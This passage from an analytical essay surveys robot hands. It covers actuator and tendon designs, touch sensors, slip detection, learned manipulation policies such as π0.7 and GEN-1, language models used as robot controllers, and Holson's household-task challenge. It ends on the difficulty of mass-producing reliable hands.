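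The hand has roughly 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 in each fingertip. Merkel cells pick out details half a millimetre across. Meissner corpuscles respond to vibrations of 3 to 40 Hz, such as those from an object starting to slip. Pacinian corpuscles respond to faster vibrations, up to 500 Hz or more, such as those travelling through a tool. Ruffini endings sense the skin stretching.

Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* describes two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, though she can still see and feel with the rest of her hand. She fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, struggles to turn another the right way round, and takes about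 four times as long.

This is one person doing one task. Good eyesight and a healthy brain did not make up for the missing touch, but she did light the match, so the loss slowed her down without making the task impossible. She might also have sped up with practice, since she had just lost a sense she had relied on all her life.

### Fitting twenty motors into a hand

A robot hand with 20 independently driven joints needs at least 20 actuators. A human hand weighs roughly 400 grams, so in a robot hand of the same weight the actuators could average at most 20 grams each, and that would leave no weight for bones, wiring or skin.

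A fingertip that pushes with 50 newtons at a distance of 8 cm from the knuckle needs 4 N·m of torque at the knuckle. By the scaling law for motors, an RI50 motor shrunk from 193 grams to 20 could sustain about 0.036 N·m, so it would need a gear ratio of about 110:1 even if the gears had no friction. A finger with that much gearing is hard to push backwards, and a knock can damage its gears. The designer can accept a weaker finger, build a bigger hand or put the motors somewhere else.

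Many recent hands keep the motors in the palm and fingers. One example is the Wuji Hand, which has 20 driven joints and weighs less than 600 grams (Pei, *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, 2026). Because each motor connects directly to its joint through a small gearbox, the controller can work out the finger's position from the motor's. According to *MIDAS Hand* (2026), which describes an open design of this kind, such hands are also easier to maintain and can be bolted onto an ordinary robot arm without making it longer. The drawbacks are heat, limited force and the cost of so many small motors.

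The alternative is to put the motors in the forearm and have them pull the fingers with tendons, as human forearm muscles do. This allows slimmer fingers and bigger motors. Robonaut 2, a humanoid that NASA built with General Motors, had 16 finger motors in each forearm and used braided tendons. However, a tendon can only pull, so full control of n joints takes at least n + 1 tendons, and giving each joint its own opposing pair takes 2n. Tendons also stretch and rub, and *PACT* (2026) points out that bending the wrist can disturb the fingers if their tendons run through it.

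Robot tendons also wear out and, unlike human tendons, do not heal. *PHD-Hand* (2026) describes tendons that fray, slip at their knots and lose tension. The DEX-EE, a three-fingered research hand, records the total work each tendon has done so that users can replace it before it breaks, according to Shadow Robot's *Shadow DEX-EE Series Specifications* (2026).

Better control software can compensate for friction in a robot hand's tendons, though it can't stop them from fraying. In an experiment Pei reports, a neural network learned to predict the forces in a finger's tendons to within 3% of the motors' maximum. Using the network improved a controller's tracking of fingertip position by 50%.

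Linkages, which are rigid bars, can both push and pull, so each movement needs only one motor and nothing goes slack. They make strong, stiff and cheap hands. But three independent linkages are hard to fit into one finger, so the typical linkage hand has 6 motors for 11 or 12 joints and its fingers curl in a fixed pattern. These hands are the most common type on early commercial humanoids, and one sells for about $930. Newer designs are less limited. For example, DexLink, an academic hand, drives 20 joints with 16 motors, weighs 320 grams and costs under $400.

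Pei finds that products launched in 2026 increasingly mix these methods, using tendons to curl the fingers strongly and motors or linkages in the palm to spread the fingers and move the thumb. The human hand divides these tasks in much the same way.

### How the hands compare

| Hand | Driven joints | Payload | Fingertip force | Weight | Touch sensing | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human hand | 20–24 | 20 kg or more | about 70 N | about 0.4 kg, without forearm | about 17,000 receptors | n/a |
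| Robonaut 2 | 12 | over 9 kg | 22 N | n/a | force sensors in the fingers | n/a |
| Shadow Dexterous Hand | 20 | 4 kg | n/a | 4.3 kg, with forearm | 17 cells on each of two fingertips | over $100,000 |
| SharpaWave (2025) | 22 | 40 kg | over 20 N | 1.3 kg | over 1,000 tactile pixels per fingertip | n/a |
| Honda hand | 16 | 5 kg in durability tests | 50 N | n/a | 288 channels, plus fingertip force sensors | n/a |
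| MIDAS Hand (2026) | 13 | n/a | n/a | n/a | 283 cells | under $3,000 in parts |

The figures for Robonaut 2 and MIDAS and the price of the Shadow Hand come from Pei. The rest of the Shadow row comes from Shadow Robot's *Shadow Dexterous Hand Technical Specification* (2025). The SharpaWave row comes from a company announcement in RoboticsTomorrow, *AI Robotmaker Sharpa Reaches Key Milestone With Mass Production* (2025), and an entry in the directory Humanoid.Guide. The Honda figures come from Honda's web page *Multi-Fingered Hand*. Most of the table is therefore based on what manufacturers say about their own products.

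Inference Magazine argues that robot hands are weak by comparing the 20 kg an average man can lift in each hand with the payloads of Robonaut 2 and the Shadow Hand. Both are old designs, and the SharpaWave's 40 kg payload would be twice the human figure. But payload depends on how the hand holds the object. Five fingertips that each press with 20 newtons exert 100 newtons in total, while 40 kg weighs about 390 newtons, so the SharpaWave's figure presumably describes a weight hanging from hooked fingers. That is useful for carrying a bucket but much less so for gripping a smooth pipe.

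Fingertip force is a better guide. Honda reports that its hand can sustain a fingertip force of 50 newtons for 150 seconds. A person can briefly pinch harder than that, but muscle can sustain only a fraction of its peak force, which for a pinch is 21 to 28 newtons. If Honda's figure is right, weak fingers are no longer a general limit on robot hands. However, Honda doesn't list the hand's weight, and a heavy hand is easier to make strong.

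Speed has improved less. The Shadow Hand moves its joints through their full range about once a second. Honda's fastest joint turns at 180 degrees per second, so it would also take a second to bend by 90 degrees and straighten again. People can drum their fingers several times a second. Springs can make robot hands faster. The Awiwi hand from DLR, the German space agency, stored energy in elastic tendons and reached about 3,500 degrees per second, more than five times what its motors could manage alone. It also survived a blow from a 500-gram hammer.

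Robot hands have become much cheaper. The 22-joint Dex5-S costs about $6,500, a small fraction of the price of a Shadow Hand. Pei also notes that several cheap hands can now form all 33 grasps in a standard list of human grasps, so this test no longer separates good designs from poor ones. Grasping an object is much easier than doing something useful with it.

### How robots feel

Vision often fails at the moment of contact because the hand blocks the view of the object. Touch sensors supply the missing information, and most of those in robot hands work in one of three ways.

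Resistive sensors contain a material whose electrical resistance changes when something presses on it. They are simple and cheap, and can resolve details of 0.2 to 2.5 mm. The reading for a given force depends partly on whether the force is rising or falling, and may differ between two sensors from the same production line. Fabisch and colleagues list response times of 50 to 90 milliseconds for resistive sensors. One cycle of a 40 Hz vibration lasts 25 milliseconds, so a sensor that slow misses much of what Meissner corpuscles detect.

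In a magnetic sensor, small magnets sit in soft rubber above a chip that measures their field. Touching the rubber shifts the magnets, and the chip's measurements can distinguish a sideways tug from a direct push. This matters for grip because an object about to fall tugs sideways on the skin. Magnetic sensors work best for light forces and need recalibrating as their magnets weaken. A steel tool can also disturb the field.

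Camera-based touch sensors film the skin from behind. In each fingertip of the DEX-EE, two small cameras film about 500 white dots on the inner surface of a silicone skin, and a computer calculates the shape and force of a contact from the dots' movement. Such sensors can resolve details of 0.03 to 0.1 mm, whereas people feel two points on a fingertip as one unless they are at least about 3 mm apart. But the camera and its light take up space, so it is hard to cover a palm this way. A camera that takes 50 pictures a second also can't follow vibrations above 25 Hz. The DEX-EE detects faster vibrations with accelerometers that take 1,000 readings a second.

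Inference Magazine's comparison of 17,000 human receptors with hands that have 17 or 94 sensors is therefore out of date for fingertips, where the SharpaWave has about as many tactile pixels as a person has receptors, but it still holds for the rest of the hand. The number of sensors is also a poor guide to what a robot can perceive. Perla Maiolino, who works on artificial skin at Oxford, stresses in *The science of human touch* that people constantly press, slide and adjust to find out what they are touching (Maiolino, 2025), so good touch requires skilled movement as well as good sensors.

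Detecting slip is one of the most useful things a robot can do with touch. Two fingers that each press with force N can hold up a weight of at most 2μN, where μ is the coefficient of friction. A 100-gram object weighs about 1 newton. If μ is 0.5, each finger must press with at least 1 newton, but if a film of water cuts μ to 0.05, each must press with at least 10 newtons. A hand that can't detect slip has to grip every object as hard as it would a wet one, which can damage fragile objects such as eggs and connectors.

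ARIA, the British agency behind the dexterity programme that Read founded, describes an attempt to solve this in *Giving robot hands a sense of slip* (2026). The company Touchlab made a printed skin called TACTO, which measures how force spreads across a fingertip, and fitted it to the Shadow Hand. In one experiment, an AI model used the skin's signals to help a robot hold melting ice, which keeps getting more slippery. Zaki Hussein, Touchlab's founder, says the results suggest that slip detection may not need very fast or elaborate sensors.

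The skin also kept working through repeated demonstrations at a robotics conference in June 2026. That is encouraging, but a few days is short compared with a factory's working year, and the article gives no success rates. Hussein says robots still need models that can interpret touch across different objects and tasks. Rich Walker, a director of Shadow Robot, suggests unscrewing lids as a test, because a robot that opens one carefully placed bottle may fail on the next.

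Researchers make little use of the touch sensors they already have. In Fabisch and colleagues' review, 62 papers described robots that sensed their own joint positions or forces. Only 18 of these also used touch, and 7 of those 18 reduced the touch data to an average or to a signal that contact had occurred. The reviewers conclude that good touch hardware already exists. Communications of the ACM reports that single robot fingertips can beat human ones at sensing fine detail and small forces, but that complete robot hands remain far behind. These findings don't suggest that insensitive fingertips are the main reason robots are clumsy, though covering a whole hand with durable skin is still an unsolved problem.

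### Does a robot need fingers?

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) defines a dexterous hand as one that can change an object's pose without putting it down. A two-jawed gripper does badly by this definition because it "can hold almost anything and reorient almost nothing."

Fabisch and colleagues found that complex hands do more kinds of task but turn objects no better, though their evidence is correlational. Across 93 hands, the numbers of fingers, joints and motors all correlate with how many kinds of task researchers have shown a hand doing, with coefficients from 0.37 to 0.50 (1 would be a perfect correlation). None of the three correlates significantly with the number of ways a hand can move an object within its grasp.

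The analysis of in-hand movement covers at most 31 hands, too few to rule out an advantage for complex hands. For one kind of in-hand movement, the correlation with the number of motors is 0.40 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.67). That is slightly higher than the 0.37 that the review accepts as evidence that motors widen a hand's range of tasks. A larger sample might well show that complex hands are better at in-hand movement too.

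Some simple machines are more convincing evidence that robots can handle objects well without humanlike hands. One gripper with two fingers and a single motor can move an object in three independent ways by pushing the object against its surroundings. Hands with three or four fingers and only four motors can control all six ways a solid object can move. None of these hands looks human, and their fingers are better placed than ours for turning objects. If it has time, a robot can also put an object down and pick it up differently, or pass it to its other arm.

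Binder gives the example of amputees who farm and weld with split hooks, which have one moving part and no sensors. Someone using this kind of hook won the prosthetic arm race at the Cybathlon, a competition for assistive technology, beating people with motorised hands. But the wearers have human brains, often have a second, natural hand, and can feel the pull of the cable through the harness. So a skilled controller can do a lot without fingers, but two hooks may not be enough for every job on a farm.

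Pei, however, reports that a study by the electronics maker Xiaomi analysed 1,827 factory procedures and found that hands with 17 to 21 degrees of freedom achieved 15 to 38% higher average success at stable grasping than hands with 6 to 15. The gains diminished above 23. Xiaomi has an interest in the result because it makes a 21-joint hand. Factories had also written the procedures for human workers. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that fingers help a robot take over a person's job unchanged, but it doesn't rule out making the product another way.

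### Redesigning the work

Factories already avoid fingers wherever they can. Brooks notes that one German company, Schunk, sells more than 1,000 varieties of parallel-jaw gripper, and that no one has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use. The packaging industry has adapted to suction cups by using soft parcels that they can grab easily. Binder expects much more work to be done without fingers once AI does it, and compares this to programming agents, which write code without typing on a keyboard.

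Makers of humanoids want their robots to take over existing jobs without any redesign, using the same tools and workbench as the person who did the job before. Whether this is cheaper than redesigning the task depends mostly on how many identical workstations there are. If it costs $100,000 to redesign a task so that a gripper can do it, the cost across 1,000 workstations is $100 each, much less than even a cheap robot hand. Across two workstations it is $50,000 each, which would buy seven Dex5-S hands. AI could make the engineering cheaper, but someone would still have to build and test the new equipment, perhaps while production is stopped.

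Fast growth also favours redesign, because engineers can lay out new factories for machines at little extra cost. If the number of factories doubles every year, half are less than a year old at any time and seven-eighths are less than three years old. Robots most need to work in places built for people at the beginning, when most factories are old.

The table below sorts industrial tasks by what they require of a hand. Each row is a judgement rather than a measurement, except where the text above or the earlier teleoperation results are relevant to it.

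| Task | What it demands | What would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Digging and heavy lifting | force and reach | excavator or crane |
| Moving boxes, sheets and panels | hold on one flat face | suction cup |
| Welding, drilling, painting | steady control of one tool | tool bolted to the arm |
| Loading parts into machines | firm grip on a known shape | parallel jaws |
| Bolting together large parts | alignment, some sense of force | two arms with jaws and tool changers |
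| Small screws and connectors | precision and touch | special tools, or fingers |
| Cloth, hoses and cable | several contacts on something floppy | two arms, or three fingers |
| Repair of old equipment | reach, feel, improvisation | fingers with touch |

Much of the construction, machining and assembly in Binder's automated economy falls in the first five rows. If the sorting is roughly right, most of the physical work of expanding industry does not need a humanlike hand. This weakens the second premise of the bottleneck argument, that the work requires what robots lack, but doesn't refute it, because a factory can stand idle if robots can't fit a single connector.

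Cloth is easier for robots to handle than it looks. Operators have used two-armed robots with simple grippers to fold towels, slowly but almost without failure. Fabisch and colleagues cite work in which one finger opposing two others was enough to pick up a cloth, fold it and trace its edge. Sewing a garment is harder, but an economy that is mainly building machines needs few garments.

Wiring matters more because almost every machine and building contains it. A cable bends differently each time, and the hand may block the view of the socket its plug has to go into. Designers can eliminate some wires, as they did when printed circuit boards replaced hand-wired electronics, and they can shape the remaining plugs so that a gripper can hold and insert them. But workers still assemble most car wiring harnesses largely by hand, although carmakers have had decades and a strong financial motive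 to change that. Either the redesign is difficult or human labour has been too cheap to make it worthwhile. AI would change whether the redesign is worthwhile much more than how difficult it is.

Repair is the hardest work to redesign for robots, because each fault is different and the machine already exists. New equipment can be designed for easier repair. Each finger of the DEX-EE hand comes off with six screws and one connector, so a robot with a screwdriver and a gripper could plausibly replace it, though the whole finger would then have to be sent away for repair or scrapped. But an automated industry would start with existing power stations, mines and machine tools, whose designers assumed that people would repair them by hand.

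## What robots have learned to do with their hands

Nobody can write out in advance every movement that a repair in an old power station will need, so roboticists have largely stopped programming hand movements line by line. Instead, they train neural networks, called policies, that take in readings from the robot's sensors and output its next movements.

The most common training method is imitation. A person teleoperates the robot through a task hundreds of times, and training adjusts the policy to make the operator's movements as probable as possible in the same circumstances. Formally, it maximises the average of log π(a | o, c), where π(a | o, c) is the probability that the policy assigns to the operator's movement a, given the sensor readings o at that moment and the instruction c.

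Small mistakes are a problem for robots that learn by imitation, because they lead to situations that no demonstration covered, where further mistakes are more likely. A policy that makes 50 decisions a second makes 1,500 in half a minute. If each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a drift the robot can't recover from, 14% of half-minute attempts fail. Demonstrations that include mistakes and corrections help, because they teach the policy how to recover.

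In reinforcement learning, the robot tries the task itself, and training makes the movements that led to success more likely. The robot can end up better than its teachers, but it needs a lot of practice. Ten thousand half-minute attempts would take a real robot 83 hours, and someone would have to put the objects back after each one. A simulator can run thousands of copies of the robot at once and reset them instantly, but the practice only helps a real robot if the simulated physics is accurate.

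### Why contact is hard to simulate

An arm moving through empty air is easy to simulate, but contact is harder because forces change abruptly. A 100-gram part bounces on a steel surface with a stiffness of a million newtons per metre with a period of about 2 milliseconds, so the simulator needs time steps much shorter than that. Most simulators save time by making surfaces softer than they really are. This simplification matters little when simulating a foot hitting the ground, but it matters a lot for a key entering a lock.

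Friction also changes abruptly, because an object stays put until the sideways force on it exceeds μN, the coefficient of friction times the normal force, and then slides. A small error in μ can therefore change the outcome. Suppose a finger pushes a box 10 cm wide at a point 12 cm above the table. The box slides if μ is below 5/12, or about 0.42, and tips over if μ is above it. If a simulator assumes 0.40 when the true value is 0.45, the robot will learn to slide a box that actually falls over. Dust or a damp fingertip can change μ by much more than 0.05. Cloth and cables are even harder to simulate, because they bend at every point and touch themselves.

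The usual remedy is to vary the friction, weights and sizes at random during training, so the policy learns movements that work across the range. In 2019 OpenAI used this method to teach a Shadow Hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube, with about 13,000 years of simulated practice. A conventional program calculated which faces to turn. The hand solved the hardest scrambles in only two of ten attempts.

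Learning by imitation soon proved much cheaper. In 2023 a group led by Stanford researchers built ALOHA, a pair of teleoperated arms that cost less than $20,000. It learned tasks such as slotting in a battery from about ten minutes of demonstrations each, with 80 to 90% success. In July of that year, Google announced RT-2, which *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) calls the field's "GPT-3 moment". Google had taken a large model that already handled text and images and trained it to produce robot movements directly. Such models are called vision-language-action models. A robot controlled by one doesn't have to learn what a teapot is from its own demonstrations, because the model already learned that from text and images.

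### From camera image to motor command

Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, makes some of the best-documented models of this type. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe its model of April 2026, which works like this:

1. Up to four cameras take pictures, including one on each wrist. Software shrinks each picture to 448 by 448 pixels and adds up to six frames from the preceding seconds as a short memory.
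2. A separate network breaks a broad instruction such as "clean the kitchen" into steps such as "open the fridge door". An image generator can also draw what the scene should look like a few seconds later.
3. A network with 4 billion parameters, which began as one of Google's vision-language models, processes the pictures, the angles of the robot's joints and the text. The text also specifies the speed and quality of work wanted.
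4. A smaller network starts from random numbers and refines them in five rounds into 50 successive targets for the joints. At 50 targets a second, this is one second of movement.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of these while the networks prepare the next batch.
6. A simple controller at each joint sets the motor's torque to τ = K(q* − q) − Dv, where q* is the target angle, q is the actual angle, v is the joint's speed, and K and D are constants.

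The random numbers in step 4 let the policy choose between different ways of doing a task. If some operators reached around a cup on the left and others on the right, a policy that averaged their movements would knock the cup over.

No step uses a touch or force sensor. The robot can still control force roughly, because the controller in step 6 works like a spring. If the stiffness K is 100 N·m per radian and an obstacle stops a joint 0.05 radians short of its target, the joint applies a torque of 5 N·m. The policy can press harder on a surface by setting a target farther beyond it. All the robots in these experiments had grippers with two parallel jaws.

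### Results on real robots

π0.7 makes espresso, folds laundry, builds cardboard boxes and peels vegetables. On tasks in its training data it often succeeds more than 90% of the time, and it roughly matches earlier models that the company had trained separately for each task. On new tasks, or familiar tasks on an unfamiliar robot, success falls to between 60 and 80%. Ai and colleagues warn that "new" is hard to define, because such a large dataset may contain something similar. They also tested the robot in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data, where it followed most of its instructions and did much better than its predecessors.

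Their most informative test compares the model with human teleoperators. The company had collected its shirt-folding data on small, light arms, and then tried the task on a pair of much heavier industrial arms. Ten experienced teleoperators, with an average of 375 hours of practice on various robots, also tried it on the heavy arms for the first time. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and the model 80%. Operators of the small arms had often tilted the gripper, but the model approached the cloth from straight above, which suited the heavy arms. On this task, the model already controls the heavy arms about as well as an expert operator does on the first attempts. Matching a person's bare hands would be harder, and an operator would improve with practice.

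The model can also learn from spoken coaching. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when told to, but it could when a person talked it through each step. The company then trained another network to give those instructions. The robot did about as well with the network as with the person, and the company did not have to collect new demonstrations of the arm movements.

Google DeepMind reported in March 2025 that its Gemini Robotics model averaged 79% on six long tasks, such as folding an origami fox, after training on thousands of demonstrations of each. Generalist, an American company that trains models for many kinds of robot, has since reported higher success on simpler tasks. Its April 2026 model, GEN-1, averaged 99% on several of them, up from 64% for the previous version, according to Wallstreetcn's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*. The training data had grown to more than 500,000 hours.

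A later version, GEN-1.5, can attempt a new task after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. In another test, Generalist's researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot laid the banana against the table and swept with it. When they gave it a dustpan, it used its other arm to push the blocks onto it. Wallstreetcn notes that a demonstration this short can't teach a robot how to grasp and can only indicate which of its existing skills to use.

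Figure, a Californian maker of humanoids, also wants its robots to work in unfamiliar places. According to Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, a system Figure presented in October 2026 lets humanoids apply learned skills in homes they have not been in before. A demonstration video is weaker evidence for this than counted trials such as Physical Intelligence's.

### General language models as robot controllers

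In September 2026, general-purpose language models unexpectedly became good at controlling robots. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI employee connected the model to a robot arm and gave it some paintbrushes. It produced a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge after five iterations (Williams, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, 2026). The arm cost about $150 (Huxiu, *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？*, 2026). The model chose where the tip of the arm should go, and ordinary software calculated the joint angles.

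Huxiu also reports that GPT-6 Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20. Fitting the piece takes more accuracy and control of force. The model was also too slow when someone had it directly control a four-legged robot's walking at 50 commands a second, and the robot ran for only five seconds.

*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared ways of using the same model on a two-armed robot. When the model controlled the movements from camera images, it picked the right object in 90% of attempts, against 30% for conventional control software. When it could only choose from ready-made movements, it scored 25% on an easier test. Each attempt cost about $5. If a person paid $20 an hour could do the job in ten seconds, the labour would cost about 6 cents, so the model would have to become roughly 90 times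 cheaper to compete on that task.

The broadest test so far, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), had language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practiced each task five times, keeping only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra fitted a part onto a cart correctly all ten times. But the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

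The hands were simulated, so worn gears or weak motors can't have caused these failures, and GPT-6.2 Astra used the same hands to fit the part onto the cart. The way the simulation models cloth and contact, or the design of the hand, may partly explain them. But five practice attempts is very little training compared with the hundreds of demonstrations typically used to teach a robot a task.

### Is progress speeding up?

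Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot benchmarks into one index. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% by November. Precision tasks showed no measurable progress in that year but improved sharply in the next three months. General language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every model built specifically for robots.

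Playground's headline figure is a ninefold gain in three months in the best policy's odds of beating π0, a 2024 model from Physical Intelligence. Those odds are now about 104 to 1, which implies they were about 11.5 to 1 before. The share of contests won therefore rose from 92% to 99%, a smaller gain than "ninefold" suggests. The share of tasks completed is easier to interpret, and it also rose faster than before.

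Playground, which offers evaluations of robot models, finds that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved and that robots are still slow. It projects that if the pace of progress since September continues, the best system will within a year complete about 90% of the most difficult tasks on a prominent real-robot benchmark, with each task taking minutes and costing about $12. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, particularly when it includes the release of two unusually good language models.

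Robots can also carry out longer tasks. Holson, a roboticist who set the well-known challenges described below, wrote in September 2025 that learned activities typically lasted 10 to 30 seconds. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a form of memory for tasks longer than ten minutes. Reliability matters more in longer tasks. If a robot can't notice and correct its mistakes, a 20-step job succeeds only 12% of the time when each step works 90% of the time, and 82% of the time when each step works 99% of the time.

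### Brooks's case against learning from video

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in September 2025 that these methods would not produce dexterity. He starts with three earlier successes of machine learning: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. Brooks says engineers had carefully prepared the input in each case, though people often credit the successes to "end-to-end" learning, in which a network works out everything between the raw input and the answer.

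Speech systems cut sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers had developed to keep speech intelligible. Image systems used convolutional networks, which look for the same pattern everywhere in a picture and have a structure based on studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models receive text already divided into pieces from a vocabulary of about 50,000 common words and word fragments. No comparable methods exist for preparing touch data, because nobody has had a reason to record touch, send it over a distance and play it back. Brooks concludes that companies training humanoids on videos of people's hands are collecting the wrong data, because human dexterity depends on touch.

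Brooks also thinks robots are learning the wrong thing. A policy maps current sensor readings to immediate actions, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away, and calls the idea that humanoids will soon replace people in manual jobs "pure fantasy thinking". His company makes wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investment, though his arguments don't depend on that.

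The historical part of the argument is weaker than it looks. Since about 2020, many image models have dropped convolution and learned directly from a grid of small patches, and some speech models learn from the raw sound wave. These systems needed more data, but they worked at least as well. So engineered input stages look more like a way to save data than a requirement. Saving data still matters for touch, because there is so little touch data.

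The claim about plans is also somewhat weaker now. π0.7 has a separate network that chooses the next step, and a general language model can write its own plan, but neither uses touch to adjust the plan.

### Holson's fifteen tasks

In the same month, Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson published a good test, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. It lists fifteen household tasks that he thought would require new techniques. He wrote that existing robots had no force feedback at the wrist, little control of individual fingers, no sense of touch, and a precision of 1 to 3 cm. To pass, a robot had to do a task autonomously in an uncut video, but it could take up to ten times as long as Holson did. He thought the hardest tasks were at least a year away, and that hanging up a dress shirt was 3 to 10 years away.

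Physical Intelligence completed most of the first-round tasks within about three months. The table shows the results at the time Holson set a harder second round in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with round knob: done | Self-closing push door: not done | Self-closing pull door: done |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: done | Turn a sock inside out: done | Hang a dress shirt: not done |
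| Tools | Clean a window with spray: done | Make a peanut butter sandwich: done | Use a key: done in an easier form |
| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: done | Use a dog-waste bag: done | Peel an orange: only with a tool |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter: done | Clean peanut butter off the gripper: done | Wash a greasy pan: done |

Two other groups completed the round-knob door and rolled-socks tasks. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* credits Physical Intelligence with 11 of the 15 tasks, a count that appears to include the orange. The company doesn't count the orange because its robot used a metal tool. The easier version of the key task let the robot pick up the key from a table, whereas in the original someone dropped a keyring into its gripper.

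Physical Intelligence's robots did all this with simple grippers and no force or touch sensors. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated what's possible with vision-only and simple manipulators." The wrist cameras make up for some of the missing touch. They are close enough to the jaws to show the rubber on the fingers bending or the bread giving way under a knife, and the policy can learn from those images how hard to press.

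One success was enough for a medal, though, and the robots were not reliable. According to Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), on average they succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. Holson adds that they might have failed with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards working more generally seems to take ten times as much data. He now thinks useful home robots are at least 6 years away, down from his earlier estimate of at least 15. He doesn't go lower because Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009 but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

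The results count against Brooks's view that dexterous work needs rich touch data, at least for tasks of this difficulty. They are weaker evidence about learning from videos of people, because Physical Intelligence relied mainly on teleoperated demonstrations for these tasks. Evidence on that is only beginning to appear. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that its models develop the ability to transfer skills from human video to robots as they get larger. In August 2026, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model trained first on more than a million hours of first-person human video. The company claims in its press release to have found a "scaling law", meaning that performance improves predictably with more human data. If that holds up, it would contradict Brooks directly.

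Only a profitable dexterous humanoid could prove Brooks's forecast about profit wrong before 2035. So far the forecast looks reasonable. Physical Intelligence had no revenue in October 2026, when it was discussing a valuation of about $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). It also mostly uses arms with grippers rather than humanoids. At the August 2026 games in Beijing, humanoids broke sprinting records but struggled with practical tasks such as hammering nails (Nature, 2026, *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws*). But a factory can buy a useful pair of robot arms without buying a humanoid, so the forecast could prove right and still matter little for industrial growth.

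### What touch adds

The fairest way to test the value of touch is to train the same kind of policy with and without it. ForceVLA, an academic system from 2025, added readings from a wrist force sensor to a policy based on π0. Across five contact-heavy tasks, such as inserting a plug and peeling a cucumber, average success was about 23 percentage points higher than without the sensor. The gain is large, but the researchers chose tasks where force matters most, and a wrist sensor is much simpler than skin with thousands of receptors.

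More demonstrations can sometimes make up for a lack of touch sensing. Holson had expected the key and peanut butter tasks to require force sensing, but Physical Intelligence got them to work by collecting more data. Cameras still can't show hidden contact or very slight slips, so touch sensing is likely to be most valuable for wiring, repair and reducing the last few per cent of failures.

### How much of the gap is hardware?

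Physical Intelligence's experiments come close to separating the effects of hardware and control, because they change the training but keep the robot the same. For Holson's tasks, the company also trained a standard vision-language model that had never learned from robot data. It never succeeded, and on average got 9% of the way through a task. The version that had learned from robot data succeeded 52% of the time. π0.7 dropped from over 90% on familiar tasks to between 60 and 80% on new ones. The grippers were the same type throughout, so this drop also mostly reflects what the model had learned.

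Variety of data seems to matter as well as quantity. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their robot data, the model did much worse on new tasks than when they removed a random fifth. Collecting varied data costs money but doesn't require a scientific breakthrough. In a year of full-time work, 250 people could record half a million hours, the amount used to train GEN-1. Users can also add data where a robot fails. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) describes a start-up called Almond whose two-armed robot learned, after four days of such adjustments, to smooth the edges of spacers used in robots of its own kind. This is a small part of building a robot, but an industrial explosion would depend on this sort of work.

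Hardware clearly stopped the robots in two of the fifteen household tasks. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it could not peel an orange without a tool. One roboticist chose the tasks, and they are not a representative sample of industrial work, so this fraction does not measure hardware's share of the gap. GPT-6 Astra's failures with the puzzle piece are harder to attribute. They could come from the model, the lack of force sensing, or loose joints in a $150 arm. Testing the same model on a precise arm would help distinguish these causes.

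For the many tasks that a person can already do by controlling a robot with simple grippers, most of the remaining gap in success is probably due to data and control. Hardware matters more for speed, for work in tight spaces, and for turning small objects within the hand. It will also account for more of the gap as control improves. When a policy folds shirts as well as expert operators do on the same arms, copying those operators more closely will not help much, and further gains must come from practice, better sensors or a better gripper. Some hardware fixes are modest. For example, Physical Intelligence says it should make the gripper narrow enough for a sleeve in its next hardware revision.

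## Making robots in large numbers and keeping them working

A laboratory can make one narrower gripper in a few days and have an engineer nearby when it breaks, but a factory owner needs thousands of hands that are all alike and run for months with little attention.

### Why a good prototype can be a bad product

A hand with about 20 driven joints contains hundreds of small parts. Suppose assembling it takes 300 steps and each step goes right 99.9% of the time. Then 26% of hands would leave the line with a fault, and 45% of two-handed robots would have at least one faulty hand. A technician can fix a faulty hand on a prototype, but a factory making 20,000 robots a week would have to rework about 10,000 hands a week.

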